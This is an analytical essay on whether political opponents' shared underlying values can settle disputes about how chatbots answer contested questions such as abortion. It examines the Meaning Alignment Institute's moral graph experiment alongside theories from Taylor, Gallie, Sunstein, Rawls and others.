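# Whether agreement on underlying values can settle political disputes about how AI should behave

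## The claim that opponents share values beneath their positions

AI companies have to decide what their chatbots say about contested moral questions, and users want different answers. The moral graph is one proposal for making that decision. Its designers work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organization that won a grant from OpenAI to involve the public in shaping a chatbot's behavior. They ask people what a chatbot should consider in a particular situation, and then which of those considerations are wiser than others. The answers form a map of values that a company could train a model to follow. The proposal rests on the hope that political opponents mostly care about the same things and that their disagreements look deeper than they are.

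Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried the process on 500 Americans with three divisive prompts. One was about a boy who won't do his homework, another was about the weapons of the January 6 rioters, and the third read, "I am a Christian girl and am considering getting an abortion ..."

One participant was certain that the chatbot should reply, "Do what Jesus would want you to do. Don't do it," and added that going ahead would be murder. Many other Americans would want the chatbot to tell the girl that the decision is hers and explain where she can get an abortion safely. No single reply would satisfy both sides. The case is realistic. Dotto (2026), in *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación*, reported that chatbots steer women toward sources of disinformation about abortion, and that a handful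 of American companies now influence intimate medical decisions with little transparency.

### Why a shared chatbot produces a deadlock

A society can live with disagreement about abortion partly because advice comes from many people. A pregnant girl can choose whether to ask a priest or a school nurse, who may tell her different things. A widely used model concentrates control over the advice. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and whoever sets the model's general behavior sets it for all of them. One side loses if the model advises against abortion, and the other loses if it helps her arrange one. Refusing to discuss abortion is also a decision about what help she gets, and so is giving an even-handed list of viewpoints, since people also disagree about what counts as neutral.

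*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a post that sets out the Meaning Alignment Institute's motives for the project, warns against resolving these disputes by giving each side its own model. In the near term, it predicts, Republicans and Democrats would each tune models to rile up their own voters and erode the other party's base, and the models would compete at fabricating stories that make people angry. Later, as armies, parties and banks replace staff with AI, each system would serve only its boss's objective. Human subordinates sometimes refuse; the post mentions soldiers who would not launch nuclear weapons and fund managers who turned down dishonest profits. It calls their AI replacements "artificial sociopaths" and describes them as loyal, knowledgeable, cheap and without qualms.

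Those are drawbacks of models that people build to fight for a side, and they may not apply to a chatbot that merely answers a worried girl in the terms of her own church. But the girl in the prompt is torn, so sorting users by side does not tell a company which model should answer her. On the other hand, the post admits that users prefer models that match their ideology, which puts a single "wise" model at a disadvantage. Klingefjord and colleagues also accept separate personalized models, along with voting, as a fallback for disputes in which one side can win only if the other loses.

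### Positions, slogans and values

Whether opponents share values depends heavily on what counts as a value. A position is what a person wants done in a case, such as "the chatbot should advise against abortion". An underlying value is something they care about for its own sake that leads them to a position. Slogans are separate from both. Klingefjord and colleagues class "Defund the Police" and "Abortion is Murder" as ideological statements, meaning statements or beliefs that aim to justify one political arrangement over another.

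The paper bases its account of values on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who treated them as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Suppose someone is picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend. She needs one that is open, and she wants one that allows for intimacy. Only intimacy is a value here, because she cherishes it, while being open is just a means to having dinner. The paper then defines a value more precisely as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, where paying attention to them is, for that person, part of living well. A values card is a short written statement of one such set.

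Their paper applies the scheme to the abortion prompt in a table, condensed below.

| Preference | Rule | Values, defined broadly | Values as criteria for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftist abortion policies | "Pro-choice" | Freedom, agency | Encouraging the girl to choose for herself, with no other agenda; finding steps that affirm her autonomy |
| Rightist abortion policies | "Follow the word of the religious leader" | Authority, tradition | Finding people in her life who have more wisdom and experience; helping her see her life as someone older would |

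Freedom and authority still seem opposed, but the criteria in the last column are mostly compatible. A person can want the girl to make up her own mind and also want her to talk to somebody older first. This gives some support to the claim that opponents share values beneath their positions. But a value can be real and attractive to everyone without being the one that produced the position. The rightist row has no entry for the life of the fetus, which is what the participant who wrote of murder was talking about.

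The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, acknowledges that some positions have no value beneath them. People also take up an ideology through peer pressure, or because they enjoy a sense of common cause. In such cases, the report notes, the chatbot that interviews participants tends to find something else that really matters to them. Their opponents may care about that too, but since it did not lead anyone to the position, sharing it gives no particular reason to expect the position to change.

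### How slogans could create an illusion of conflict

In the same report, the Meaning Alignment Institute considers the common belief that humans disagree on values "at least partly" an illusion that comes from ideological commitments. Its example is the World Values Survey, which asks 60,000 people whether they agree with statements such as "we rely too much on science and too little on faith." Respondents disagree about that statement, but they aren't asked what ways of living they think faith or science protects. The institute expects that their answers to that question would overlap far more.

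Joe Edelman, one of the designers, gave the plainest version of this claim in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024). He said people use the word "values" for political banners, for norms they want everyone to follow, and for ways of living that they personally find meaningful. In his view, people fight over the banners but agree much more about the ways of living, which are the reason the banners and norms exist. As an example, he rephrased part of the slogan "My Body, My Choice" as the idea that people have their own information about their own lives and grow by wrestling with their own decisions. He said the idea stops being divisive when it is put that way.

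His host, Spencer Greenberg, observed that the rephrasing removes the conclusion about whether abortion is okay. Edelman agreed that this omission was important. He accepted that people go on disagreeing about policy, but argued that talking about values first helps them agree on outcomes later, as happens when people deliberate. His claim is therefore that opponents have more in common in their values than in their policy positions, not that they secretly want the same reply for the girl.

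People with no stake in the moral graph have made a similar argument. Slate Star Codex's *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* responds to Ozy, a blogger who held that conservatives have different goals, rather than different means to the same goals. The essay's counterexample is foreign aid. People who say that a country should look after only its own citizens have given money after foreign disasters. People who say that all humans count equally almost never propose moving the American budget for poor people's health care to clinics in Africa, where a dollar goes further. Both camps have an instinct to favor fellow citizens and an instinct to help people anywhere, but each builds its stated principle from one and dismisses the other as noise. This is a good reason to distrust stated principles as evidence of what people care about. The essay also concedes that the foreign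 aid budget "still has to be some specific number", and shared instincts do not determine that number.

### Three links between shared values and a settled reply

For the moral graph to end the deadlock over the girl's question, three things have to be true together:

1. Opponents share underlying values.
2. The shared values determine what the AI should do.
3. Opponents accept the behavior that results.

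Values need to narrow the possible replies enough that neither side much minds which one the girl gets, but they need not dictate every word.

Opponents may not share the values that matter to a dispute. When a pregnant girl asks a chatbot about abortion, one person may hold that the fetus has a claim on her and another that it has none, which leaves the chatbot's designers with no agreement to work from. Even if both want the girl to find someone wiser to talk to, one may mean her pastor and the other a counselor at a clinic, or an aunt who once had an abortion. The chatbot has to name somebody, or at least ask a question that leans one way, so the two would still disagree about what it should say.

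Both people might approve the value and agree that a certain reply follows from it, but one of them might still not accept the reply after learning that girls who get it often go on to have abortions. The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges that people who endorse the cards may not endorse a model trained on them, and that satisfaction will probably fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. When Klingefjord and colleagues published their paper, they did not yet know whether users would prefer such a model.

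Values also tend to give less guidance as they become easier to share. The institute asks people what a model should take into account instead of how it should reply, because people agree more readily on the more abstract question. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that values meant to hold for all humanity must be so general (justice, fairness, welfare) that they become too coarse to direct an AI system. The moral graph's designers would answer, correctly, that their cards are much more specific than "justice", but only evidence can show how specific a card can get before opponents stop sharing it.

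### Four places where a disagreement can sit

Removing slogans from a dispute helps only if the slogans were causing it. In *TruthSplit*, Stieger, Terberger and colleagues (2026) built software that compares interpretations of the same argument under different worldviews and sorts the disagreements into value conflicts, different definitions, different assumptions and different priorities. They tested whether people found the program clear and usable but left testing whether its diagnoses are correct for later, so the categories are a working scheme rather than a finding. A slightly different division is more useful for AI behavior, because somebody has to apply the values to cases that nobody foresaw. People can disagree about which values take priority, what words mean, what the facts and consequences are, or how to apply the values to a particular case.

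A familiar difficulty is that people who share values may rank them differently. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one person who values free speech because it enables truth-seeking and democratic debate, and another who wants limits on harmful speech because dignity and safety come first. Both might care about speech and safety, but if each wrote the rules for an AI moderator, the two moderators would delete different posts. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that some such conflicts have no correct weighting, because values such as liberty, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. The moral graph's designers are more hopeful. They look for a further value that explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, respect for the person one is talking to might explain when to be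 honest and when to be tactful.

Everyone wants an honest chatbot, but Klingefjord and colleagues show that "honesty" can name several distinct values. One person may mean matching each statement to the strength of the evidence, another choosing words that the listener won't misread, and a third speaking from the heart when that feels risky. A chatbot that hedges every sentence would satisfy the first person but might strike the third as evasive.

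Disputes can also come from different beliefs about how the world works. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of three debates about AI risk, found that the speakers disagreed more about what will happen and what causes what than about which outcomes are desirable. Two people can fear the same catastrophe and disagree about whether slowing AI development makes it less likely. The abortion case involves factual disputes too; the participant who wrote of murder also wrote that the baby feels pain. However, facts and priorities are not always easy to separate. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that people can disagree about which facts matter, and more data will not settle that.

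Disagreement over how to apply a shared value is the easiest kind to overlook. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, a student asks a chatbot that is instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot might give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. Part of the dispute is over what "helpful" means. But two teachers who both take it to mean "good for the student's learning" could still disagree about whether the chatbot should refuse or explain.

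In the moral graph, values cards spell out what a person means by a word, judgments about which value is wiser address which value takes priority, and the stated context of each judgment narrows where it applies. The graph does not record what participants believe about facts.

### Real convergence and verbal agreement

Opponents who endorse the same values card have really converged if they also agree on what the value requires in a particular case. If they would apply the same words differently, their agreement is only verbal. The two people who want the girl to find someone wiser agree verbally, but one is thinking of a pastor and the other of a clinic. They have really converged if each would be content for the chatbot to send her to the other's adviser.

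Klingefjord and colleagues, who designed the moral graph, hold themselves to something close to this standard. They warn against "values" that bridge differences by being vague, and they want values specific enough that sharing one means something. In its earlier post, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed treating two differently worded values as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situations. By the same test, two people who endorse identical wording hold different values if it would lead them to different choices. Applying the test means showing both people actual replies to the girl and asking which ones fit the card. Participants in the trial judged cards and stories about people who changed their values, but nobody asked them to compare replies.

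## Theories of agreement at one level and disagreement at another

The best-known version of the idea that people in a dispute can agree at a deeper level comes from Fisher and Ury's *Getting to Yes*, a negotiation manual first published in 1981. They advise people to focus on interests, meaning the needs, desires, concerns and fears that lead someone to take a position, instead of on the positions themselves. The LitCharts study guide to the book retells its standard example, in which two men in a library quarrel about a window. One wants it open for the fresh air and the other wants it shut because of the draft. The librarian opens a window in the next room, which satisfies both men.

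The interests the librarian found were compatible but not shared, since one man cared about air and the other about drafts. According to the manual, as quoted in Right Attitudes' *Negotiating Without Giving In* (2021), opposed positions have shared and compatible interests behind them, "as well as conflicting ones."

The abortion dispute is harder to settle than Fisher and Ury's library dispute because each side cares about what happens to somebody else. Someone who thinks abortion is murder doesn't get what he wants if a chatbot leaves him alone but helps a girl find a clinic. Fisher and Ury also describe their method as practical rather than moral advice. Two sides can reach a good settlement without either learning anything about what is right.

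### Moral learning and balancing values

The moral graph's designers want participants to learn something, and they draw on Charles Taylor, whose definition of values they also use, to explain how that could happen. Taylor's *Explanation and Practical Reason* begins with the dispute over abortion. Some people find it clear that a fetus is not a person, so ruining a woman's life to preserve it would be absurd. Others find it equally clear that the fetus is alive and human, so ending its life is murder. Neither side can persuade the other, and many people conclude that reasoning cannot settle moral disputes.

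Taylor thinks this conclusion rests on a mistaken picture of moral argument, in which a good argument must defeat an opponent who clearly and wholeheartedly rejects one's most basic principles. He replies that hardly anyone is such an opponent. Even the Nazis didn't openly defend killing innocent people; they claimed that their victims were not human, or had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger. Calm inspection shows that these excuses are baseless. So an arguer can start from something the opponent already accepts and show him what it commits him to. Taylor calls this reasoning "ad hominem" because it starts from a particular person's commitments, not because it insults him.

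Taylor adds an idea about science from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Rival scientific outlooks can differ even about what counts as a test, so there may be no neutral standard for choosing between them. But one can give a convincing account of how moving from Aristotle's physics to Galileo's improves someone's understanding, and there is no equally convincing account of the reverse move. Taylor suggests that people can sometimes settle moral disagreements in the same way, by showing that a change of view was a gain in understanding.

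Klingefjord and colleagues build this into their definition of wisdom. For a given person and context, value A is wiser than value B if, once the person learns to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B in that context. This can happen because A clarifies what was really important about B, which is Taylor's gain in understanding, or because A balances B against other things that matter. The paper credits the idea of a balancing value to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls such a value "more comprehensive." For example, a father torn between keeping his daughter safe and letting her roam might come to care about her growing competence, and so let her cross the quiet street this year and the busy one next year. He still cares about her safety and freedom, but he no longer has to choose between them.

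Links in the moral graph record judgments of this kind. Participants make these judgments after reading transition stories, in which a language model briefly describes someone moving from one value to another. One attraction of the scheme is that nobody has to find an ultimate moral principle, because each step only has to improve on the one before.

The abortion dispute fits Taylor's method less well than the Nazi case does. Both sides already accept that murder is wrong. Someone who thinks the fetus is human will see "it isn't a person" as the kind of excuse Taylor wants to expose, while the other side considers it plainly true. His method works when one side's excuse is flimsy, but most people who have thought about abortion would not call either side's best argument flimsy.

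The comparison with Galileo also sets a demanding standard, because a change of view counts as a gain only if the reverse change can't be convincingly described as one. A woman who comes to trust her own judgment over her pastor's can describe the change as growing up, but so can a woman who changes in the opposite direction. A convincing account of one change is therefore weak evidence of a gain unless someone has also tried to write a convincing account of the reverse and failed.

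### Words that all sides honor and dispute

People may never agree on what some words mean. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that the proper use of certain concepts involves endless disputes about their proper use. He imagines a bowling game without points or referees, in which "the champions" are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height or spin. All of them learned the game by imitating the same great team, or line of teams, whose play had all these features. Because fans weigh the features differently, each group sincerely calls its own team the champions.

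For a concept to work like this, it must be a term of praise for something complex, whose parts people can rank differently in importance. What deserves the praise must also change with circumstances nobody can predict. The concept's users must know that others dispute their use, and they must all acknowledge the authority of the same original example. Gallie adds that their rivalry should plausibly help sustain or develop the original achievement; otherwise they have little reason to keep disputing the same word.

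His own examples were art, democracy, social justice and membership in a religion, and he thought the phrase "a Christian life" fit his conditions best. That suggests Christians will have difficulty agreeing on how to answer a prompt that begins "I am a Christian girl." The participant who wanted the chatbot to say "Do what Jesus would want you to do" appealed to an example whose authority every Christian accepts. Another Christian could appeal to the same example to argue for mercy toward a frightened teenager. They agree that the girl should live a Christian life, but that does not settle what the chatbot should tell her.

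Splitting a disputed word into several, as the values cards do with "honesty," helps people who use the same word for different things. Gallie considered the objection that his competing teams might be like this, with one trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and only imagining that they compete. He answered that the competition is real as long as the teams take their styles from the same model and each claims to be playing that game best. For the same reason, splitting the word doesn't help two Christians who each claim that their reply is the Christian one, since both would reject separate cards for "Christian life as obedience" and "Christian life as mercy."

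Reasonable people can still change sides. In the bowling game, a fan who is already wavering may see one superb performance and switch teams for a good reason, while committed fans of other teams are impressed by it but don't switch. If values work the same way, then even if participants correctly judge that the woman in a transition story became wiser, it doesn't follow that everyone who holds her old value should give it up.

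According to *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie's original thesis is unclear and highly controversial, and he applied it to only four concepts, which did not include honesty. Many of the values people want in a chatbot may be easier to define than the concepts he did include, such as Christianity and social justice.

### The same values with different weights

People can mean the same things by their values and still want different replies. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the chatbot to support the girl's own choice and to connect her with someone older and wiser. Ann puts 60 percent of the weight on choice and 40 percent on guidance, and Ben does the reverse. The chatbot could help the girl think the decision through by herself, or urge her to talk to an older person before she decides. Ann and Ben agree on how well each reply serves each value, on a scale from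 0 to 10.

| Reply | Choice | Guidance | Ann's total (60/40) | Ben's total (40/60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help her think it through | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Urge her to talk to someone older first | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Ann's total is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4, or 7.0, for helping the girl think it through and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9, or 6.0, for the other reply. Ben's totals are the reverse. They share both values and every judgment about the replies, but they disagree about what the chatbot should say. Averaging their weights doesn't settle the disagreement, because at 50/50 both replies score 6.5.

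Ann and Ben would each give an 8 to a chatbot reply that scored 8 on both values, and both would prefer it to the reply they started with. Such a reply is like the window in the next room, and a balancing value is most useful when it leads people to one. A reply that scored 6.5 on both values would only be a compromise, since each of them would like it less than their own favorite. Whether a reply that scores 8 on both is available depends on the case, and Ann and Ben cannot create one by sharing more values.

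People who weight the values differently also often make the same choice. If helping the girl think it through scored 7 on guidance instead of 4, Ann's total for it would be 8.2 and Ben's 7.8, and both would choose it. People who share values agree on a case when one reply is much better on one value and only slightly worse on the other.

Value pluralists would object to the table itself. If Berlin was right that basic values have no common measure, there is no correct exchange rate between choice and guidance for Ann and Ben to discover. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of the most polarizing issues, arguing that several coherent moral frameworks can support opposite positions, often with no principled middle ground. The researchers therefore designed their chatbot to clarify a user's values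 by arguing for the other side, and they don't count movement toward the middle as success. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale after talking to an AI may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to an authority.

That last worry also applies to judgments about wisdom. But even if pluralism is true, a balancing value can turn up in a particular case, as it did for the father and his daughter. Pluralism only gives us a reason not to expect one every time.

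### Agreeing on a principle or on a case

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that judges who disagree about fundamental values manage to decide cases together by relying on "incompletely theorized agreements." People rarely reason all the way from a general theory to a concrete result, and they can leave out either the theory or the result.

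People often agree on a principle but not on how it applies to particular cases. They know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Legislators have created large regulatory agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable," without agreeing on what those words require. Someone who was not a party to the agreement must then make many of the important decisions about what it requires. When a company trains a model on values that people agree on only in the abstract, its staff or the model must make those decisions.

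People can also agree on a case without settling the reasons. In Sunstein's example, one person wants to protect an endangered species because humans have obligations to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might provide a medicine. All of them can support the same law. The philosopher Jacques Maritain told a similar story about the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed about the rights, on condition that no one asked them why. A list of rights is still fairly general, so it can leave out specific cases as well as reasons, and governments that signed up to this one have gone on disagreeing about what the rights require.

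Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argued that people need agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech to make a constitution, and agreement on particular practices to live under one. He is more interested in the particulars. Sunstein (1995) observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when participants in a legal dispute disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. The moral graph's designers do the opposite, leading participants from what the chatbot should say to what it should consider. Sunstein prefers agreement on particulars partly because judges have many cases and little time. He also thinks that people who have to live together show respect by leaving each other's deepest commitments alone when they can decide a case without attacking them.

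The political philosopher John Rawls put more trust in abstractions. His "overlapping consensus" is an agreement on basic principles of justice among people with different religions and philosophies. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, explain that each group has to support the principles for its own moral reasons. Rawls did not want a mere truce, which would probably collapse when the balance of power shifted. Dryzek and Niemeyer borrow an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. A Christian may support religious toleration because each person is responsible to God for his own beliefs. A secular follower of John Locke may support it because force cannot change what people believe, and a follower of John Stuart Mill because society benefits from the free interplay of ideas.

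Waldron himself doubted that these people would end up supporting the same toleration. Their reasons justify somewhat different policies, and the differences emerge just when people need the principle to settle an important dispute. An overlapping consensus can therefore be merely verbal. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that everyone in the example is some kind of liberal, so it is weak evidence of whether people who are further apart could reach a similar consensus.

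### Accepting an opponent's values without ranking them alike

Dryzek and Niemeyer instead propose meta-consensus, in which opponents accept each other's values as legitimate without agreeing on which should come first. Meta-consensus can also cover beliefs and choices. Opponents may find each other's factual claims credible while disputing them, or agree on which options deserve consideration while preferring different ones.

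They illustrate this with the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. One group put the local community's needs first, thought the road served them, and wanted to keep it open. A second group put the environment first, thought the road harmed it, and wanted to close it. The third group also put the environment first but wanted the road open because they believed it could help the environment, for example because tourism would make more people care about the forest. The second and third groups shared a top priority but disagreed about the road because they held different beliefs about its effects, while the first and third groups agreed to keep it open despite having different priorities.

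A citizens' jury of twelve people deliberated about five options for a road in a rainforest, one of which was to close it. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors, but by the end seven favored closure. None of the jurors was ever hostile to the community or to the environment. During the deliberation they came to doubt that the road gave the community much useful access, and took more seriously the claim that any open road would bring development into the rainforest. Much of the shift came from these changes in their beliefs about consequences, which questions about values alone would not have revealed.

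The same paper describes a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado that involved much deeper moral conflict. The sixty to seventy participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. An activist refused to go on until the group stopped treating AIDS as a moral issue, but the Christians saw it as entirely a moral issue. From the beginning, both sides wanted to reduce suffering and death, but this shared value didn't get them past the impasse.

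The activists and the fundamentalist Christians made progress once they realized that neither side would change the other's values. They agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives." Their recommendations included moral education in schools, which the activists still objected to, and sexually explicit material aimed at the gay community, which the Christians still objected to. The Christians still believed that the state should not protect gay people's rights. When a later conversation about whether being gay is a lifestyle choice threatened to become a heated argument, the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

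This is encouraging, because people with irreconcilable moral views agreed on a policy that both sides could accept. But the agreement depended partly on offering different programs to different audiences. A chatbot could do the same by answering each user in the terms of their own community, which is close to the personalized models that the moral graph's designers accept as a fallback. That approach would be little help to a girl who belongs to a church and is considering an abortion.

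Someone also has to decide which values are legitimate. Dryzek and Niemeyer don't want a meta-consensus to cover Nazi values or crackpot science, and they warn that elites can manipulate what it covers by attaching popular symbols to their preferred outcomes. For the abortion prompt, a lot would depend on whether the life of the fetus counts as a legitimate concern for a chatbot to raise, which is one of the things the two sides disagree about.

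### What to expect from a chatbot, and whether it needs values at all

These ideas lead to different expectations about what would happen if opponents endorsed the same values and then read a chatbot's actual replies.

| If this idea fits the dispute | What opponents would do when they read the replies |
|---|---|
| Interests behind positions | Both accept a reply that meets their separate concerns, if there is one |
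| Gains in understanding | Come to prefer the reply based on the wiser value, and not go back |
| A balancing value | Prefer a new reply to the ones they originally wanted |
| Essentially contested concepts | Each insist that their own reply is the one that fits the value |
| Value pluralism | Understand each other perfectly and still choose differently |
| Agreement on a principle only | Approve of the value and divide over the reply |
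| Agreement on a case only | Approve of the reply and perhaps divide over the next one |
| Overlapping consensus | Agree for their own reasons, but perhaps not in the hardest cases |
| Meta-consensus | Want different replies but accept that the other side's concern belongs in the conversation |

More than one of these theories can be right, since a dispute about homework may turn out differently from one about abortion. Only the first three rows describe outcomes in which opponents clearly end up wanting the same reply, and the outcome in the first row doesn't require them to share a value.

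If people can agree on cases without sharing reasons, a company might look for replies that both sides accept instead of seeking agreement on values. An opponent of abortion and a supporter of abortion rights might both want the chatbot to ask the girl whether anyone is pressuring her. The opponent may be thinking of a boyfriend who wants her to end the pregnancy, and the supporter of parents who want her to continue it. They can approve the question without discussing autonomy or the fetus.

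If the girl answers that her parents insist on her having the baby, the two people will probably want the chatbot to say different things next, and their agreement on the question doesn't help. A chatbot has to reply immediately, in far more situations than any panel could review, whereas a court can wait for a new case and argue about it then. This is why Klingefjord and colleagues want values that carry over to situations nobody has discussed. Companies can also train a model directly on highly rated replies, from which it will extrapolate, but Klingefjord and colleagues point out that it is then hard to see which values each rating represents.

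The best argument for working from shared values is therefore that they guide a model in new cases, but new cases are also where shared values are least reliable. Gallie noted that a person's proper use of a contested concept in one situation gives others no sure guide to how that person will properly use it in the next.

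## What 500 Americans agreed on in the moral graph experiment

The moral graph's designers tried their process on 500 Americans in the fall of 2023, providing some direct evidence on whether political opponents endorse the same values for a chatbot. In its first report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute concluded that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values ChatGPT should use in replying to a girl considering an abortion, "despite having different views about abortion itself." There is fairly good evidence that participants as a whole agreed, but much weaker evidence that the parties agreed with each other, because neither the report nor the later paper gives the votes by party.

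### From a prompt to a map of values

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. They don't mention matching it by religion, which would have been useful because one prompt begins "I am a Christian girl."

Each participant chose one of the three prompts, about abortion, homework or the January 6 weapons, and told a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If someone offered a rule or a slogan, the chatbot might ask what good thing the rule protected, or about a time the person had lived by it, or about somebody they admired. The chatbot then wrote up the person's answers as a values card, which the participant could edit. The process took about 15 minutes, and 97 percent of participants ended up with a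 card.

When a new card closely resembled an existing one, the participant saw the existing card instead and said how well it fit. Merging cards this way affects how much agreement the graph contains, because everyone who accepted the same card counted as holding the same value. When the designers checked afterward, 95 percent of participants felt their merged card represented them well.

Participants next chose other people's cards that seemed wise for their prompt, and then read three transition stories. In one, a parent moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity." To write it, GPT-4 first proposed a purpose that both values shared, in this case a sense of achievement and personal growth. It then explained why curiosity might serve that purpose better than discipline alone. Participants said whether the person had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. If enough of them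 agreed, the designers drew a link from one card to the other.

The designers picked the winning values in each context using PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. It counts secondhand endorsements. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser still, then Alice's vote helps Carla's value even if Alice has never seen it. A value can therefore win without many people choosing it directly.

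In the abortion case, the designers found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value was "Informed Autonomy," which came up in 22 percent of them, or about 13. As more judgments came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues consider this a success because the process found the value of people with relevant experience. That may be a good way to find wisdom, but direct votes are a better measure of how many people agreed.

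### What participants endorsed

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. On the homework prompt, participants broadly agreed that sparking the boy's curiosity is wiser than just disciplining him. On the abortion prompt, they thought it wiser to help a confused person engage with her confusion than to help her follow her intuition. They also preferred helping her find mentors or explore her options to giving her a bulleted list of viewpoints, as ChatGPT often did at the time. They ranked helping her think critically about those viewpoints higher still. In the religion part of the graph, the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth," under which ChatGPT would consider a person's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience.

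These are all views about how to counsel someone facing a decision. A company could learn something from them, but a Republican and a Democrat can both hold them and still disagree about whether the chatbot should tell the girl where the clinic is.

In a survey after the process, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented. Klingefjord and colleagues also had a language model rate how ideological each person's opening message was, looking for political slogans, strong judgments about other people's lives and attempts to persuade. People who began with slogans were about as likely as anyone else to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. This is decent evidence that strongly ideological people didn't feel the chatbot had misrepresented their values, but it doesn't show how they judged the stories.

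Participants then saw their own value beside two neighbors in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. When asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, 89 percent said yes. An appendix gives the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because a participant could think her value's position was fair and still prefer it to the winner.

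About 75 percent of participants gained respect for the others, and 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values. Those are good results for a 15-minute exercise on abortion and January 6, but people who gain respect for their opponents often don't change their minds about what should happen.

Participants judged values and stories about values, but never a model's replies, so the experiment can't show whether they really converged or only agreed on the wording. The paper includes a sample conversation in which a parent asks what to do about a child who doesn't want to take his Ritalin. One of the paper's authors played the parent, GPT-4 replied with the help of winning cards from the graph, and no participant rated the conversation.

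### Where the conflicts went

Klingefjord and colleagues give four explanations for how such divisive prompts produced a coherent graph.

- **Slogans.** The main explanation is that many conflicts were illusory, because what one side offered was a slogan.
- **Contexts.** Two values may apply at different moments. Comforting the girl and helping her weigh her options aren't rivals if the chatbot does one when she is in distress and the other when she is ready to decide.
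- **Balancing values.** Some conflicts are real, but both sides can agree that a third value is wiser than either of theirs.
- **Omission.** When none of this worked, which happened about 4 percent of the time, the designers left the conflict out. The graph then makes no recommendation between the two values, and the model has to use its own discretion.

Only the explanation about slogans directly supports the hope that opponents already share underlying values. A balancing value would be a new agreement, which is arguably more impressive than an existing one. Omission doesn't explain agreement. The designers call slogans the main reason but don't count how many conflicts each explanation accounts for.

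The design of the process partly explains the agreement. Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute wrote that it had designed the process to filter out disputes over who should win and who should lose. The interview is meant to draw out personal values rather than a group's goals. Participants then choose what is "wise" rather than what serves their side, and the final step assumes that some balance of values exists. The institute considered this filtering acceptable if most problems have a solution that both sides can live with. People who believe that an abortion kills a child may not think the abortion dispute has such a solution, and for them the process set aside the main dispute before anyone voted.

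The institute expected that people determined to fight for their side would get around these filters and create cycles in the graph, with one group saying that value A is wiser than B and another saying the reverse. The trial produced only one small cycle, whose links the designers ignored when they picked the winning values. The scarcity of cycles is some reason to think participants weren't simply voting for their side.

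The evidence would be stronger if participants had compared the values that divide the parties most. GPT-4 selected the comparisons by grouping values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, and the graph's 100 links connect fewer than 3 percent of them. Many of the other pairs would not be worth comparing, such as a value about homework and one about riot weapons. But a missing link can also mean that two values aim at different things. In the homework case, participants found neither "igniting curiosity" nor "fostering a healthy family environment" wiser than the other. The designers call a move between two such values a "shift in focus" and don't want a link for it. That makes sense for homework, but in the abortion case each side may think the other is focusing on the wrong thing, and the graph would leave their values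 unlinked without showing that they disagree.

### Two rules for drawing a link

The 2023 report and the 2024 paper describe different rules for deciding when participants agreed. In the report, the Meaning Alignment Institute says that it dropped a link if a substantial minority thought the change in the story went the wrong way, or if the answers were too scattered. In this version, participants could call the change a gain in wisdom, a loss, or a move to an unrelated or parallel concern, or say they were unsure. According to the paper, a link needed only a majority who agreed that one value was wiser, and participants could answer yes, no or not sure.

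The choice of rule matters a great deal for a claim about the parties. Suppose 8 Democrats and 7 Republicans judge a story, and every Democrat says yes and every Republican says no. The majority rule would produce a link from this party-line split, but the report's rule would reject it.

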